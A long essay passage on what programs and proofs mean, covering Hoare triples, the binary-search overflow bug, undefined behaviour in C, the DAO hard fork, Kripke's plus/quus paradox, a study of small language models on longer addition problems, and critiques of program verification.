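Axiomatic semantics consists of rules for proving things about programs. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea from Alan Turing in 1949 through Robert Floyd in 1967 to Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Its basic statement is now called a Hoare triple. In today's notation, {P} Q {R} means that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when Q finishes. It promises nothing about a program that never finishes. The proof below needs three of Hoare's rules:

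- Assignment: {P with E in place of *x*} *x* := E {P}.
- Composition: from {P} Q₁ {R} and {R} Q₂ {S}, infer {P} Q₁; Q₂ {S}.
- Consequence: if P implies P′, then from {P′} Q {R}, infer {P} Q {R}.

The assignment rule is simple in practice, though it can look backwards. For *m* to be at least 5 after the instruction *m* := *s* / 2, *s* / 2 must be at least 5 before it.

A midpoint should lie between the two numbers, so the triple to prove is {*a* ≤ *b*} *s* := *a* + *b*; *m* := *s* / 2 {*a* ≤ *m* ≤ *b*}. The proof starts from the end of the program:

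1. {*a* ≤ *s*/2 ≤ *b*} *m* := *s* / 2 {*a* ≤ *m* ≤ *b*} (assignment)
2. {*a* ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 ≤ *b*} *s* := *a* + *b* {*a* ≤ *s*/2 ≤ *b*} (assignment)
3. {*a* ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 ≤ *b*} *s* := *a* + *b*; *m* := *s* / 2 {*a* ≤ *m* ≤ *b*} (composition, from lines 2 and 1)
4. If *a* ≤ *b*, then *a* ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 ≤ *b* (arithmetic)
5. {*a* ≤ *b*} *s* := *a* + *b*; *m* := *s* / 2 {*a* ≤ *m* ≤ *b*} (consequence, from lines 3 and 4)

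Line 4 holds because if *a* ≤ *b*, then *a* + *b* is at least 2*a* and at most 2*b*. Half the sum is therefore between *a* and *b*, and rounding it down cannot take it below *a* because *a* is a whole number. Line 4 depends on what "+" and "/" mean, while the other lines follow from Hoare's rules regardless.

### The midpoint of two billion and two billion

Now let *a* and *b* both be 2,000,000,000. With ordinary integers, the sum is 4,000,000,000 and the midpoint is 2,000,000,000. But Java's usual integer type has 32 bits and a maximum of 2,147,483,647. When the sum of two positive numbers exceeds this limit, Java subtracts 2³², or 4,294,967,296, which makes the result negative. The C standard leaves the result undefined.

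| Rules for addition | *a* + *b* | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary integers | 4,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 |
| Sums stop at the largest 32-bit integer | 2,147,483,647 | 1,073,741,823 |
| Java, 32-bit integers | −294,967,296 | −147,483,648 |
| C, 32-bit signed integers | Undefined | Undefined |

Hoare noticed this problem in 1969. He listed nine axioms about non-negative integers, such as *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, and observed that they are true of the infinite set of integers and of the finite sets inside computers. They remain true whether a sum that is too large stops the program, gives the largest available number or wraps round to zero. Distinguishing these systems requires another axiom, such as "max + 1 = max" or "max + 1 = 0".

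In Hoare's miniature example, the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The midpoint of 2 and 3, rounded down, should be 2. The program adds the two numbers and halves the sum, rounding down. If sums above 3 are capped at 3, it gives 1. If they wrap round, 2 + 3 is 1 and the program gives 0.

Java's arithmetic makes line 4 of the proof false. When *a* and *b* are both 2,000,000,000, *a* ≤ *b* holds, but the program computes −147,483,648, which is not between them. The proof works under every set of rules in the table if we strengthen its starting condition to require that 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b* and that the ordinary sum of *a* and *b* is at most 2,147,483,647. Hoare similarly recommended that a proof relying on a machine-dependent axiom should list that axiom among its conditions.

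So the text of a program determines what it computes only together with the language's semantics. Two people who accept Java's rules have no grounds to dispute that the answer is −147,483,648.

### The fault in binary search

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. To find the middle, programmers usually wrote (low + high) / 2. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that this line was faulty in the version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested two decades earlier in his book *Programming Pearls*. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where the fault went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke a program.

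The fault appears only with lists of about a billion entries or more, which Bloch says were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book. In Java, the negative midpoint stops the program with an error. In C, the program reads memory outside the list, with unpredictable results.

Bentley had written that the line sets the midpoint to the average of the two numbers, rounded down. His reasoning was sound for ordinary integers, but the computer's integers can overflow. In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer points out that Bentley had also called his proof "still unfinished by some standards" and had asked how one would prove that the program was free of word overflow.

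One repair is to write low + (high − low) / 2. Lumetta (2018), in lecture slides for programming students, says this is not equivalent to the old formula. The two formulas stand for the same function on ordinary integers but for different functions on Java's integers. When low and high are both 2,000,000,000, the new formula adds half of zero to 2,000,000,000, so nothing overflows.

Bloch's first repair for C was unreliable. In 2008, Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that it added two signed integers whose sum might overflow, and that the 1999 C standard leaves the result undefined. Bloch changed the code to use unsigned integers, which have no negative values and go up to 4,294,967,295, enough for the sum of any two list positions.

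Sierra (2006), in *Broken Binary Searches Oh My!*, describes programmers "haggling" over whether the problem was a type error, a bad data structure, a defect in the language, a failure of correctness proofs or just a bug. Lisp programmers noted that their language switches to larger integers automatically. This argument was about what to blame, and people could have it while agreeing about what Java does with the sum.

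### Undefined behaviour and standards in English

When the C standard says that an operation has undefined behaviour, it places no requirements on what a program does if it performs the operation. The program might wrap the sum as Java does, or crash, or do something stranger. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the machine, may also assume that the operation never happens. Suppose a programmer tries to catch overflow with the test "if *a* + 1 < *a*, report an error". The test can succeed only if the addition overflows, so the compiler may delete it. The translation is still correct by the rules of C. (Compilers that break the rules are a separate problem.)

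There are good reasons for a language standard to leave some details open. Hoare thought this "absolutely essential" because computers differ, and a language that fixed every detail would run inefficiently on some of them. But he wanted the standard to list axioms for each implementer to choose from, and C provides no such list for undefined behaviour.

Undefined behaviour differs from Waismann's open texture, which concerns cases that nobody had foreseen. The C committee foresaw overflow and recorded it as a case the rules do not cover. A programmer can look it up, avoid it, and prove that no addition in a program will overflow. This works as long as people agree about which cases the standard leaves undefined, which they have to determine by reading several hundred pages of English.

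Most widely used languages have a definition of this kind. Turner notes that Java's reference manual is almost 600 pages long. It explains a simple loop clearly enough, but its account of threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, was unclear. In 2000, the computer scientist William Pugh found that this account prohibited standard ways of making programs faster and omitted guarantees that much existing code needed to run safely. Turner thinks more precise wording would not have been enough, because the designers first needed to understand threads better.

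The committee responsible for C publishes answers to questions about what its standard means. One question was about pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. The committee decided that a compiler may treat two pointers as different even if they hold the same address, provided the program derived them from different objects. Competent readers had not found this rule in the text. The committee was doing much the same work as a court, so the contrast between programming and law is weak here. Harel and Rumpe describe agreement on a language's meaning as "partly a sociological process".

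But programmers can replace the prose with formal rules, which courts mostly cannot do. Robin Milner and his colleagues defined the language Standard ML this way in 1990. WebAssembly, which runs in web browsers, also has formal rules for every instruction. Its 32-bit addition always wraps on overflow, and it has separate instructions for signed and unsigned division. If a program finds the midpoint of 2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 by adding them and dividing by two, signed division gives −147,483,648 and unsigned division gives 2,000,000,000. A programmer may choose the wrong instruction, but the result of each can be calculated from the rules.

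Turner warns that complete definitions of real programming languages tend to be too complicated for anyone to do much mathematics with. He suggests designing new languages around a small core that people understand. People still have to agree to adopt the rules, formal or not, and a formal semantics does not settle whether a program was the right one to write.

### The DAO

In 2016, thousands of investors put money into a program on the understanding that its code would be the final authority. They then disagreed about whether to accept what the code did.

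Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and its currency is ether. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that can hold ether and pay it out. The DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) was a smart contract that worked as an investment fund. Investors sent it ether and received tokens, which they used to vote on what to fund. By 26 May, less than a month after its launch, it held 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) put this at 16% of all ether and warned of problems in the voting rules.

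Reason reported that Stephen Tual, one of The DAO's developers, had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the project was "not bound by terms of law and jurisdiction", only by code. Supporters of this idea often used the slogan "code is law". The fund's published terms likewise stated that if the English description and the program conflicted, "The DAO's code controls".

An investor who wanted to leave could call a function named "split", which moved the investor's share into a new "child DAO". The function moved the ether, made a payment to the investor, and only then set the investor's balance to zero. The payment could trigger a program belonging to the recipient. On 17 June, an attacker used a program that responded to the payment by calling "split" again, while the old balance was still in place. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin (2016), explained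 that this collected ether many times over in a single transaction. The network had executed every instruction correctly, and Buterin added that Ethereum itself was "perfectly safe".

The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. Reyes (2019), in *If Rockefeller Were a Coder*, puts the loss at $55 million, while Morris (2016), in *Fortune* the next day, put it at more than $60 million. The ether was stuck in a child DAO for about 27 days, which left time for debate.

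An open letter signed "The Attacker" defended the withdrawal as the use of an "explicitly coded feature" and quoted the fund's terms in support. The letter was copied to the nettime mailing list in *Ethereum* (substance investor, 2016). CryptoCoinsNews reported that Buterin thought its signature looked wrong, so someone else may have written it. The argument had some force whoever made it. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking Distributed, 2016), from a blog that had called for the moratorium, doubted that the event counted as a hack, because a hack is a departure from the behaviour people wanted and The DAO had no specification of that behaviour.

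Buterin first proposed freezing the ether, but programmers found that the change would expose the network to attack. The alternative was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that everyone has to adopt to stay on the same ledger. This one would move the ether out of the attacker's reach and let investors reclaim it.

Opponents of the fork pointed to Ethereum's promise that applications would run "exactly as programmed", without third-party interference. Finyear's *Consequences of an Ethereum Fork* observed that the contract had run as programmed, though not as intended. Arvicco (2016), in *A Crypto-Decentralist Manifesto*, argued that the rules must be the same for everyone, whatever their intentions, and must never change without unanimous consent. In *Let's keep the original censorship-resistant Ethereum going!* (2016), Arvicco accepted forks that correct faults in the platform but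 not forks that "bail out failed contracts".

Supporters of the fork replied that a crime was in progress and the community could stop it. In an article, the blockchain company Colony compared the fork to foiling a bank robbery. It admitted that there was no objective test for when a fork was justified, but expected people to know such a case when they saw it. An essay in Vice described the dispute as one between the "intention of the code" and the "wording of the code", and argued that people who run a network cannot hand their responsibility over to a program. Emin Gün Sirer, who had helped write the call for a moratorium, told IBTimes that doing nothing could mean months of further attacks. He saw no threat to decentralisation, since the community was demanding the fork.

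The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, declined to decide whether to fork. Wilcke (2016) wrote that "No decision is the right one" in *To fork or not to fork*, which announced a vote among ether holders to set the default in the foundation's software. The fork had 87% of the vote in the last count reported by Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. On 20 July, at block 1,920,000 of the ledger, the network moved about 12 million ether into a contract that paid investors 1 ether for every 100 tokens. The total included ether that friendly programmers had removed through the same flaw to keep it safe. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reported that about 85% of miners, who run the computers that add blocks to the ledger, adopted the change. Some opponents kept the old ledger going, without the fork, as Ethereum Classic.

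Both sides in this dispute agreed that the "split" function had paid out repeatedly because its instructions allowed it to, and neither offered a new reading of the code. The "intention of the code" could only mean what the developers and investors had wanted. The fork's supporters prevailed by changing the network's rules. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, part of a specification of the network, records the change as a transfer of ether from a list of accounts.

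The code could not settle whether the attacker was entitled to the ether. Even the clause that made the code controlling was an English sentence, and people could dispute whether it was binding and what it covered. Hinkes (2021), in *The Limits of Code Deference*, argues that smart contracts are instructions to computers and not legal agreements. People can promise to abide by whatever a program does, but that promise has to be a legal agreement, and Hinkes doubts that it could prevent a lawsuit without major changes in the law. Reyes recounts that after the attack, many people argued that The DAO's investors could be liable for the loss as partners in a general partnership, an obligation that appears nowhere in the code.

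## Could a sceptic about rules reinterpret addition, or a program that adds?

Both sides of the DAO dispute read the program the same way, just as two people checking the derivation of MUI both see that line 4 is legal. But people learn a rule from a limited number of examples, and a sceptic can ask what makes one way of continuing from those examples right and another wrong. Unlike Putnam's argument, this doubt applies even to derivations that someone has actually written down, because the sceptic can suggest that "replace three I's with a U" never meant what people took it to mean.

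The doubt comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write number series, and the pupil follows the order "add 2" correctly in exercises up to 1,000. When he continues the series, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Pointing to the earlier exercises doesn't help, because they also fit the order "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on". The teacher meant him to write 1,002 after 1,000, but probably never thought about that step when giving the order.

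Section 201 states the resulting paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since with enough ingenuity anyone can make any action fit the rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke considered this the book's central problem. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke presented the argument as it struck him, and scholars still disagree about whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it.

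### 68 + 57

Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. (The example works for anyone, with a larger limit if necessary, because everybody has done only finitely many sums.) She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. Kripke's sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. Perhaps she has always meant a different function, which Kripke called quus:

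- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but questions whether a speaker who used the word "plus" was asking for the sum. The sceptic also allows her a perfect memory of everything she has done or thought. If even this does not reveal which function she meant, the sceptic concludes that there was never a fact about it. Kripke called the suggestion "absolutely wild" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022), but he thought that if it is false, some fact about her must refute it. That fact would also have to show why she ought to answer 125, not just that she will.

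Her past answers cannot be the fact that settles which function she meant, because they are the same for both. She might say she was following a more basic rule. *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis* (Sprevak, 2008) discusses Kripke's example of such a rule, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless it came from joining two heaps and one of them had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. If she then gives a rule for counting, the sceptic can reinterpret the words in that rule too.

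The sceptic can respond in the same way to the mathematical definition of addition, which consists of two equations: *x* + 0 = *x*, and *x* plus the successor of *y* is the successor of *x* + *y*. Anyone can derive that 68 + 57 is 125 by using the second equation 57 times and then the first. But the second equation is supposed to hold for every number, and the sceptic can suggest that by "every number" she meant every number small enough to have come up so far.

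Mental images don't settle which function she meant either, since a picture of two heaps merging fits both. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, agrees with Kripke that a special feeling of meaning plus would not help. It is hard to see how a feeling could settle the answers to indefinitely many sums. She would also have to remember which meaning the feeling went with, which is what the sceptic is asking about.

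### An adding machine that falls from the sky

The sceptic can reinterpret an adding program in the same way as the rule about marbles, even if the program never mentions 57, because its text is made up of symbols. Sprevak gives the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a few basic instructions such as "scan symbol". The programmer may have used "scan" to mean "squan", which is the same as scanning unless the symbol is 57, in which case the result is 5.

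A physical machine might seem to escape this, because it produces an answer regardless of what anyone means. Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote in his book and in lectures in 1984. His target was functionalism, the theory that mental states are like the states of a program running on the brain. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript of one lecture.

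Every real machine has limited storage and eventually breaks down. Burgess uses the word "nultiplication" for a function that gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. If numbers above the limit have more digits than any machine could store, nothing a machine ever does will show whether it is multiplying or nultiplying.

One could say that the machine would always give the product if it had enough storage and never malfunctioned. Burgess regards Kripke's answer to this as the most important point in the lecture. Malfunctioning means failing to do what one is supposed to do, so a machine malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to be running. Feser (2012) writes in *Kripke contra computationalism* that a machine with a stuck gear could be doing exactly what some eccentric program requires, and that a freely turning gear would be the fault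 relative to that program.

Java's arithmetic is a real example. Adding two billion to two billion in Java can give a negative number, which is correct by Java's rules but an error by the rules of ordinary addition. The electrical events in the machine are the same whichever rules we use to judge the result.

The philosopher Jeff Buechner developed the argument in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), which describes a circle. People must disregard a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but they must already know the function to tell which events are breakdowns. Feser reports Buechner's answers to several attempts to escape this circle. Saying what the machine would have done if it had not broken down already assumes that it computes a particular function. Appealing to natural selection doesn't settle which program the brain runs, because for any program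 that evolution might have favoured, there is another with the same survival value. Asking the programmer gives an answer only by moving the question from the machine to a person, which is where Kripke began.

In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, Buechner (2018) extends the problem to the usual definition of computers as physical machines that perform computations, and suggests that we may never know just what computers are. Stabler (1987) had argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid Kripke's criticisms without being circular.

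An engineer would probably object that we can simply open the machine and look. A typical adding circuit treats every column of digits alike. A circuit that gave 5 whenever either input was 57 or more would need extra parts to detect those inputs, and the engineer could look for them. Finding none would be a good reason to reject the original quus hypothesis about a machine. This test works less well against nultiplication, because a machine needs no extra parts to differ from multiplication on numbers too large for it to handle. The engineer also has to know how the circuit represents numbers. For example, a component whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, but "or" if high stands for 0 and low for 1.

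Parikh, in *Language as Social Software*, gives a similar example from the semantics of programming languages. A programmer writes *x* := 2; *y* := 3; *z* := *x* × *y*. The compiler translates this into a machine program that represents numbers as strings of a's, and the program stores aa, then aaa, then aaaaaa. If a string of *n* a's represents the number *n*, the machine has multiplied 2 by 3 and got 6. But a designer might prefer to represent 0 by a, 1 by aa, and so on. In that case the same machine program takes 1 and 2 and produces 5, and it computes the function (*m* + 1) × (*n* + 1) − 1.

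So a complete operational description of what happens in the machine does not determine the program's denotational meaning, the mathematical function it stands for. We also need the coding, the compiler and the original program. Parikh thinks even these are not enough, because the notation doesn't show that × stands for multiplication or that people should read the instructions from left to right, which are both matters of practice.

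In ordinary engineering, the practice is easy to find. Burgess notes that we usually talk about machines that people designed with definite intentions, not objects that, in Kripke's phrase, just fell from the sky. A manual records how the machine represents numbers, and a language standard records what × does. The sceptic can still ask what makes the words in the manual mean what they do, but this is now the same question he asked about "plus".

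### Is there a fact about what "plus" means?

Many philosophers have suggested that a person means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can define a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers.

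The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions extend to situations we could never bring about. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near the star Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be there and still be the same kind of glass, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but that doesn't show that she has the potential to do so now.

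People are also disposed to make mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means, then 28 is correct. Jared Warren proposes counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when people are sober, rested and clear-headed. The Encyclopedia objects that a clear-headed person who answers 125 to 68 + 57 might still mean some other function and be getting it wrong. To exclude this, the definition of normal conditions would have to mention what she means, which is a version of Buechner's circle applied to a person instead of a machine.

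Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was to concede that no fact about an individual makes it true that she means addition by "plus". Other people are still justified in saying that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases. Saying so is useful because it lets customers, for example, distinguish a grocer who will count out five apples as they would from one who counts by a different rule.

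Wright argues that this solution undermines itself. It relies on facts about when people are justified in saying that Jones means addition. But the sceptic can ask what makes it true that people associate those conditions with the sentence, rather than some quus-like alternative, since their past behaviour is as finite as Jones's. The problem also extends beyond talk about meaning. Whether a statement is true depends on what it means and how the world is, so if there are no facts about meaning, it is hard to see how there can be facts about which statements are true. Parikh raises a related doubt about the appeal to the community, that a community's usage is correct only relative to some prior purpose or specification.

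David Lewis accepted the naive answer that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. On his view, some properties are more natural than others, and people mean the most natural one that fits their use of a word. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition has an extra "or". Boghossian could see no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke remarked that a Martian might find quus the simpler of the two. Wright has a different worry about appeals to simplicity, which also applies to Lewis. He thinks people know what they mean without having to infer it as the best explanation of their past behaviour.

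Wright's own reply to the sceptic starts from this kind of knowledge. Suppose a sceptic challenges me to prove that I saw rain yesterday without relying on my memory of seeing it. I could offer damp ground and weather reports, but both are compatible with my having seen nothing. Nobody would conclude that there is no fact about what I saw. The sceptic's trick is to demand that I infer one kind of knowledge from another. Wright thinks that Kripke's sceptic does the same with meaning, and that I can answer him by remembering what I intended.

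The difficulty is how an intention she formed in a moment could cover endlessly many sums. Wright points out that ordinary intentions are like this. A landowner's intention to prosecute anyone who trespasses applies to every future trespasser, although the landowner has thought of none of them individually. Wright admits that this everyday notion of intention might be incoherent. He claims only that the sceptic has given no reason to think so.

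Kripke considered the possibility that meaning plus is a primitive state, one that can't be explained in other terms. He called this desperate because it leaves the state "completely mysterious". Several philosophers think he dismissed it too quickly. Colin McGinn complained that the sceptic simply assumes that facts about meaning must reduce to other facts, and Boghossian is sympathetic to primitive facts about the contents of thoughts, though not about the meanings of words. Not every fact can be explained in other terms, so mystery alone is a weak objection. But someone who accepts primitive facts about meaning has given up explaining how a finite creature comes to mean plus.

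The remaining reply comes from section 201, where Wittgenstein called the paradox a misunderstanding right after stating it. If people had to interpret every rule before following it, they would have to interpret the interpretation too, and so on without end. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. John McDowell argues that Kripke missed this. On McDowell's reading, the sceptic wrongly assumes that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can fit some actions and not others. Someone who has learned to add sees 68 + 57 and adds, without choosing between plus and quus.

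The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one can still ask what makes her way of going on the correct one. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer, but McDowell's reading still matters to the claim that formal domains resist reinterpretation. If following a rule always required an interpretation, a checker would have to interpret each line of a derivation, and another checker could always offer a rival reading. If McDowell is right that it doesn't, then being able to describe a rival rule is not by itself a reason to doubt the line.

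### The same doubt about every word

Even if the sceptic is right, no theorem of arithmetic changes, because the argument is about the word "plus", not the function. The argument works for any word. Wright applies it to "green" and "grue", a word adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green before a certain date, or blue from then on, so everything a person called green before that date was also grue. Similarly, a sceptic could suggest that "vehicle" in Hart's park rule has always meant "vehicle until the year 2100 and pigeon after that".

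No court has heard such an argument. Courts hear disputes like those over roller skates or Fuller's truck, in which people who know English well, and who agree about everything "vehicle" has covered so far, disagree about whether it covers a truck on a pedestal. Nobody really thinks that 68 + 57 is 5, so Kripke's argument gives no reason to regard arithmetic as being as disputable as law. It does show that symbols and rules on a page are not enough to make a domain formal, because people could read them in different ways.

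Wittgenstein remarked in section 240 that people, mathematicians for example, do not quarrel over whether someone has followed a rule. He thought this agreement was part of the framework that lets a language work. In the next section he denied that this makes truth a matter of human opinion. People agree in the language they use, and what they say in that language can be true or false.

The remark is clearly right about single steps, but it doesn't by itself distinguish mathematics from the rest of language. People also don't come to blows over whether a ripe tomato is red or a bus is a vehicle, and mathematicians sometimes argue for years about whether a long proof is complete. We still need to explain why agreement in arithmetic extends so easily to cases that nobody has seen before.

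Part of the explanation is that a new case in arithmetic consists of old ones. To add 68 and 57 on paper, one adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. Each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so there are only 200 possible combinations, and a child can learn them all. A sum with a thousand digits uses the same 200. If two people get different answers, they can compare their work column by column until they find the step they disagree on, which will be something like 8 + 7. The sceptic can still ask what "move to the next column" means, but two people who actually disagree about a sum have a way to settle it. The question of whether a hoverboard is a vehicle can't be broken down into smaller questions that earlier decisions have settled.

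Sprevak's paper shows how this method could extend to every program. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, the few basic instructions of a Turing machine are enough to compute anything that a person or machine can compute by a finite procedure. So if something fixed the meanings of "scan symbol", "write symbol" and a few others, it would also fix the meaning of every program made from them. Sprevak suggests that this could even fix the meanings of all words, provided that some algorithm determines when each word applies. Programs meet this condition by design, but Waismann's open texture is a reason to doubt that words like "cat" and "vehicle" do, because an algorithm that decided every future case would leave none unforeseen.

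The claim that proofs and programs resist reinterpretation therefore depends on an assumption its supporters seldom mention, which is that the people reading them already agree on how to carry out a few simple operations. The sceptic is right that nothing on the page guarantees this agreement. In practice, though, it is about as reliable as anything in human life, and people can also build machines that carry out the operations.

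### Testing language models on longer sums

A language model also learns from a finite number of examples, but unlike the person in Kripke's story, it may actually make mistakes on cases just beyond them. In October 2026, Barman, Naim and Asher turned Kripke's argument into a set of tests in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They argued that success on a fixed benchmark does not show that a model has learned a rule, because many rules fit the same benchmark. Their tests keep the rule the same and change the size of the cases.

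Researchers trained small models on addition up to a certain length and then tested them on slightly longer numbers. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums right within that range, 13.6% with one or two more digits, and 2.3% with three or four more. Some forms of help improved accuracy on longer numbers. Qwen3-0.6B scored zero on numbers three or four digits longer than those in its training, but 34% when the researchers explicitly marked which digits belong in the same column.

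They then tested whether ten existing models, without further training, could form a rule and apply it. In one of the 214 pairs of problems, a farmer collects 16 eggs, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to produce the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d* and then use its own formula on a new problem, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% respectively when they solved the new problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas.

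In two further tests, the models were given the rule. In one, they were told a geometrical criterion, such as when three points lie on a line, and had to answer 500 yes-or-no questions. In the other, they were given a procedure for adding two numbers one column at a time and had to record the state of the calculation after each step. The table shows results for the two largest models.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
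|---|---|---|
| Apply its own formula to ordinary quantities | 86.9% | 59.3% |
| Apply its own formula when the largest quantity has 13 digits | 43.5% | 2.3% |
| Geometry: right answer | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| Geometry: right answer with sound working | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| Column addition, 5 digits | 90% | 82% |
| Column addition, 35 digits | 39% | 0% |

These are small and medium-sized open models, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, which regularly prove new theorems. The tests also mix different abilities. When Qwen3-32B received the 13-digit quantities already labelled and solved the problem directly, it scored 45.3%, hardly better than with its own formula. It struggled mostly with arithmetic on long numbers, not with using a formula.

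A test of this kind could not answer Kripke's sceptic either. A model with a perfect score at 35 digits might follow a rule that changes at 36. A model that fails might be adding badly, or it might be correctly computing some other function, in which case its answers are mistakes only when judged by addition. Barman and colleagues point out that a model is worse off than a human speaker in one respect. Other people keep correcting the speaker, while a model's test answers are checked only against recorded judgements about a fixed set of cases.

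The recorded steps showed errors that the scores did not. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums with five-digit numbers, only 24 came with a correct record of the procedure. When asked for 55,900 + 40,560, the model recorded a zero as the next digit of the answer at every step, so its final recorded state gave 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460. The researchers found the fault by comparing each recorded state with the one the procedure required, without having to decide what the model meant by "add".

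## Does a proof about a program hold for the machine that runs it?

A proof that a program meets its specification relies on the rules of a programming language. The machine that runs the program is a physical object, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will follow those rules. Kripke asked what makes it true that a machine is supposed to add. Engineers can usually look this up in a manual, and they worry about whether the machine will do what the manual describes.

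Program verification is the practice of proving programs correct. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, published two famous papers attacking it, one in 1979 about the people who would have to believe the proofs and one in 1988 about the machines that run the programs.

### Twenty thousand lines that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Someone explains a proof to a colleague, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. If readers find it interesting, they put it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. Mathematicians find mistakes by checking each other's work rather than through formal logic. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy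 Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only after a third group's proof supported the American result.

De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs could never go through this process, because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read such a proof or sketch it on a napkin. Changing one line of the program might require a new proof, so nobody would have much reason to study the old one. They predicted that no verifier would ever give that message for a real program.

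The prediction was wrong, because in 2009 a team completed a machine-checked proof about the C code of seL4, an operating system kernel (the part that controls the rest of the system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). CompCert, a compiler for C, also has a machine-checked proof. People still disagree about how widely the method can be used. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports "considerable disagreement" about whether it is practical.

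The argument about reading was weak even in 1979. John McCarthy, who had published on proofs about programs in the early 1960s, recalled in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that people in the field had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and had planned for computers to check them. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, agreed that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but saw little reason to worry about it. Human readers also miss errors. Bentley's proof of binary search had been in print for two decades when Bloch reported that the program could overflow. Whether people should trust a machine to do the checking is a separate question.

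Two of the paper's warnings have held up better. The first is that someone has to turn an informal requirement into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. The second is the "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove the safeguards that would limit the damage if it did. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. But a memory chip can fail even when a program has been verified, and a program without error handling is poorly equipped to handle the failure.

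Lipton (2019) recounts in *A Polemical Overreach* that when the computer scientist Harry Lewis chose the paper for a collection of 46 classic papers, one of Lewis's colleagues complained of its "polemical overreach".

### Fetzer's argument

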